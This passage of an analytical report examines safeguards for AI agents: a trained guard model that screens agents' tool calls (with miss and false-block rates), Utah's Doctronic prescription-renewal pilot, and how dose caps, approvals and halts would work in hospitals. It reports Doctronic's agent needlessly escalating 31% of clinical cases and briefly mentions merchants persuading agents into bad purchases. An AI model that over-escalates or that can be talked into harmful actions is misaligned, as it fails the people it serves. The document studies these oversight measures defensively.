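Payment systems apply spending limits, identity checks and fraud scoring to every payer, which is why payments have the only "low" rating for relying on the model alone. A merchant who persuades an agent to make a bad purchase still cannot get the bank to raise the spending limit. Customers can reverse many card payments, but many bank transfers are final, so a company could make its agent's purchases easier to undo by having the agent pay by card.

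Automated controls such as payment limits and dose checks carry over to agents with little change, because they work the same way whether a person or an agent submits the request. Controls that depend on a person's attention carry over less well, because an agent can produce work much faster than a pharmacist or lawyer can read it.

### A trained guard in new settings

*AgentPolicyForge*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, comes closest to a direct test of transfer. The researchers trained a guard, a separate model that judges whether an agent's tool calls break a written policy. They tested it on scenarios like those in its training and on others they describe as out-of-domain.

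The policies covered ten kinds of rule, such as caps on amounts, forbidden hours and limits on whose records the agent may open. In half the test cases, the agent's proposed calls broke a rule. Each violation used a permitted tool, so a guard could not spot it by looking only at the tool's name.

| Safeguard | Harmful-action rate, similar scenarios | Harmful-action rate, "out-of-domain" | False blocks, similar scenarios | False blocks, "out-of-domain" |
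|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 14.8% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Guard before training | 19.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Guard after training | 8.2% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 5.9% |

The trained guard let through fewer violations and blocked less legitimate work than the policy prompt did. The comparison is slightly uneven because an agent with the policy in its prompt can change its plan, while the guard only judged calls that another copy of the agent had already proposed.

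The guard did as well on the out-of-domain scenarios as on the familiar ones, but the two sets hardly differ. The researchers grouped scenarios by removing the number at the end of each name, and counted a group as out-of-domain if its name did not appear in the training material. Both sets come from the same collection of simulated databases and use the same ten rule templates, so the test measures transfer between similar settings more than transfer between different fields. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not establish that the guard can handle new kinds of policy or real deployments.

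The paper also reports a small test outside that collection, with 90 forbidden calls and 90 permitted ones. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and the guard had no training in the new setting. The guard missed two of the forbidden calls but blocked 43 (47.8%) of the permitted ones. Before training, the guard model had missed 18 forbidden calls and blocked 31 permitted ones. The new setting therefore caused most of the false blocks, and training added to them.

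A third test used records of several agents working together. The trained guard missed 18.8% of the runs that broke a policy and wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 that did not. Each run contained about 15 calls, and one false alarm was enough to flag the whole run.

A company that moved this guard to a new field and tested it only on forbidden actions might wrongly conclude that it had improved.

The researchers did not compare the guard with ordinary code, although they had written a coded check for every rule template. A coded cap of $500 works in any field where $500 is the right limit. A trained guard is more useful for policies that nobody has turned into code.

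### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewal requests. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms.

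Fixed rules limit the agent to 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. It cannot change a treatment or handle controlled drugs. In the first phase, which covers 250 patients, a physician also reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Healthesystems reports that pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

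Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

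The 97% agreement rate is generous because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as with one another, but gives no figures.

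The agent was also sometimes too cautious. Physicians judged that 31% of the cases it escalated on clinical grounds did not need escalation. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. As with any gate, that is also likely to increase the number of harmful renewals that get through.

These figures come from a small sample, and Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements, though the state has started an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no strong evidence of benefit yet. Even if 250 patients had no incidents, that would rule out only incident rates above about 1.2%. Since a physician had to authorise every renewal, a clean record would also be weak evidence of how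 safe the agent is on its own.

Later phases will test that more directly. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in the second phase, while Healthesystems says it will review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterward. Out of 1,000 requests, the agent would approve about 720, and at the first phase's rate, about 22 of those would be ones neither physician would have endorsed. A 10% sample would include about two of the 22, and the patients might already have the pills by the time anyone reviewed their cases.

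In an April letter, the Utah Medical Board (2026) called for suspending the pilot. It argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision, a reason that applies only to the first phase. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

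Utah has meanwhile expanded the programme with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

A larger study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), reversed the roles by having a model check clinicians' decisions. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Safety reports described no case where the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

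Physicians rated the errors behind those figures. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the reductions looked larger, at 19% and 22%. A hospital that used a model to evaluate its checking tool might overestimate the benefit. The study supports giving clinicians a second opinion from a model, but does not show that a model could make the decisions while clinicians check only a sample.

### From trading to hospital prescribing

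Suppose a hospital wants an agent to write prescriptions and starts from the trading controls that Wang and Saxena tested: a cap on positions, a loss limit, a source check and a halt. It adds a log and Jing's single-use approvals.

The log and the approvals carry over almost unchanged. If a pharmacist approves 5 mg and the agent then changes the order to 50 mg, the system rejects the order because it no longer matches the approval.

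The arithmetic of a cap also carries over. Imagine a drug with a limit of 4,000 mg a day. A patient has already received 2,500 mg, another 1,000 mg is due tonight, and the agent orders 1,000 mg more. The gate adds these up:

2,500 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 4,500 mg.

The total is above 4,000 mg, so the gate blocks the order. The total also has to include any other product with the same ingredient, just as a shop's refund cap has to include store credit.

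#### Setting the dose limit

Setting the limit requires medical knowledge because a safe dose depends on the patient, whereas a trading firm can choose any cap it can afford. If the limit for someone with liver disease were 2,000 mg, the patient in the example would already be 500 mg over it. Clinicians therefore have to write the rules, and the gate needs reliable facts about the patient's weight, test results, allergies and other drugs.

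The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic's agent should have to use the patient's existing health record. The state's slides later listed better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

A dose can also be too low. A trading agent that buys nothing stays within its cap, but a patient who gets a tenth of the necessary dose may be harmed. The hospital therefore needs lower limits on doses as well as upper ones. It also needs an alarm for missed doses, because a gate that can only block orders cannot make anyone give a drug.

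Models are not yet reliable enough to supply the missing judgement on their own. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a model on the records of 277 patients in England. The model flagged every patient whose medication had a problem, and wrongly flagged about 17% of the others. But it identified all the problems and the right responses for only 46.9% of patients.

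Those results suggest that the model could choose which patients a pharmacist should see. If 100 of 1,000 patients had a problem, it would flag those 100 and about 152 others, so the pharmacist would review about 252 patients instead of 1,000. The study deliberately included complex and high-risk cases, so the rates on an ordinary ward may differ. Letting the model change prescriptions unchecked would be much riskier, since it got something wrong for more than half of the patients.

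#### Checking sources and noticing harm

A second source is a weak check in a hospital, where two notes may agree only because one clinician copied the other's mistake. The gate should instead check the original test result or have someone ask the patient.

The loss limit used in trading has no good equivalent in medicine. A broker can calculate a loss from the current price, but the harm from a wrong drug can look like the illness it was meant to treat. A score that tracks how sick a patient is can trigger an alarm, but staff can't determine from it whether to stop the drug.

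The hospital should also monitor the agent's prescriptions across all patients. If a software update made the agent prescribe twice the usual amount of a drug, each dose might still be within its limit. Comparing each day's average dose with the previous month's would reveal the change.

#### Stopping the agent safely

The halt needs the most redesign because freezing orders in the simulated market let the price recover, whereas a patient who misses treatment may get worse. Medical Economics (2026) quotes Doctronic's example of someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills and cannot get an appointment for three weeks. Missing doses raises that person's risk of a stroke or heart attack. Doctronic has an interest in this argument because it sells automatic renewals, but the risk is real. The medical board pointed to the opposite risk, that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may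 stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

Stopping the agent therefore has to be separate from stopping the treatment. The right response depends on the drug and the patient:

| When the agent stops | What should happen to the treatment |
|---|---|
| The patient takes a stable daily tablet | It continues for a fixed number of days, until a clinician reviews it |
| A drip needs frequent adjustment | A named clinician takes over at once |
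| The patient may be having an allergic reaction to the drug | Staff stop the drug and treat the reaction |

In all three cases, the halt can stop the agent from starting new drugs or raising doses. The hospital has to decide how to handle everything else before the agent goes live, and make sure somebody is on duty to take over.
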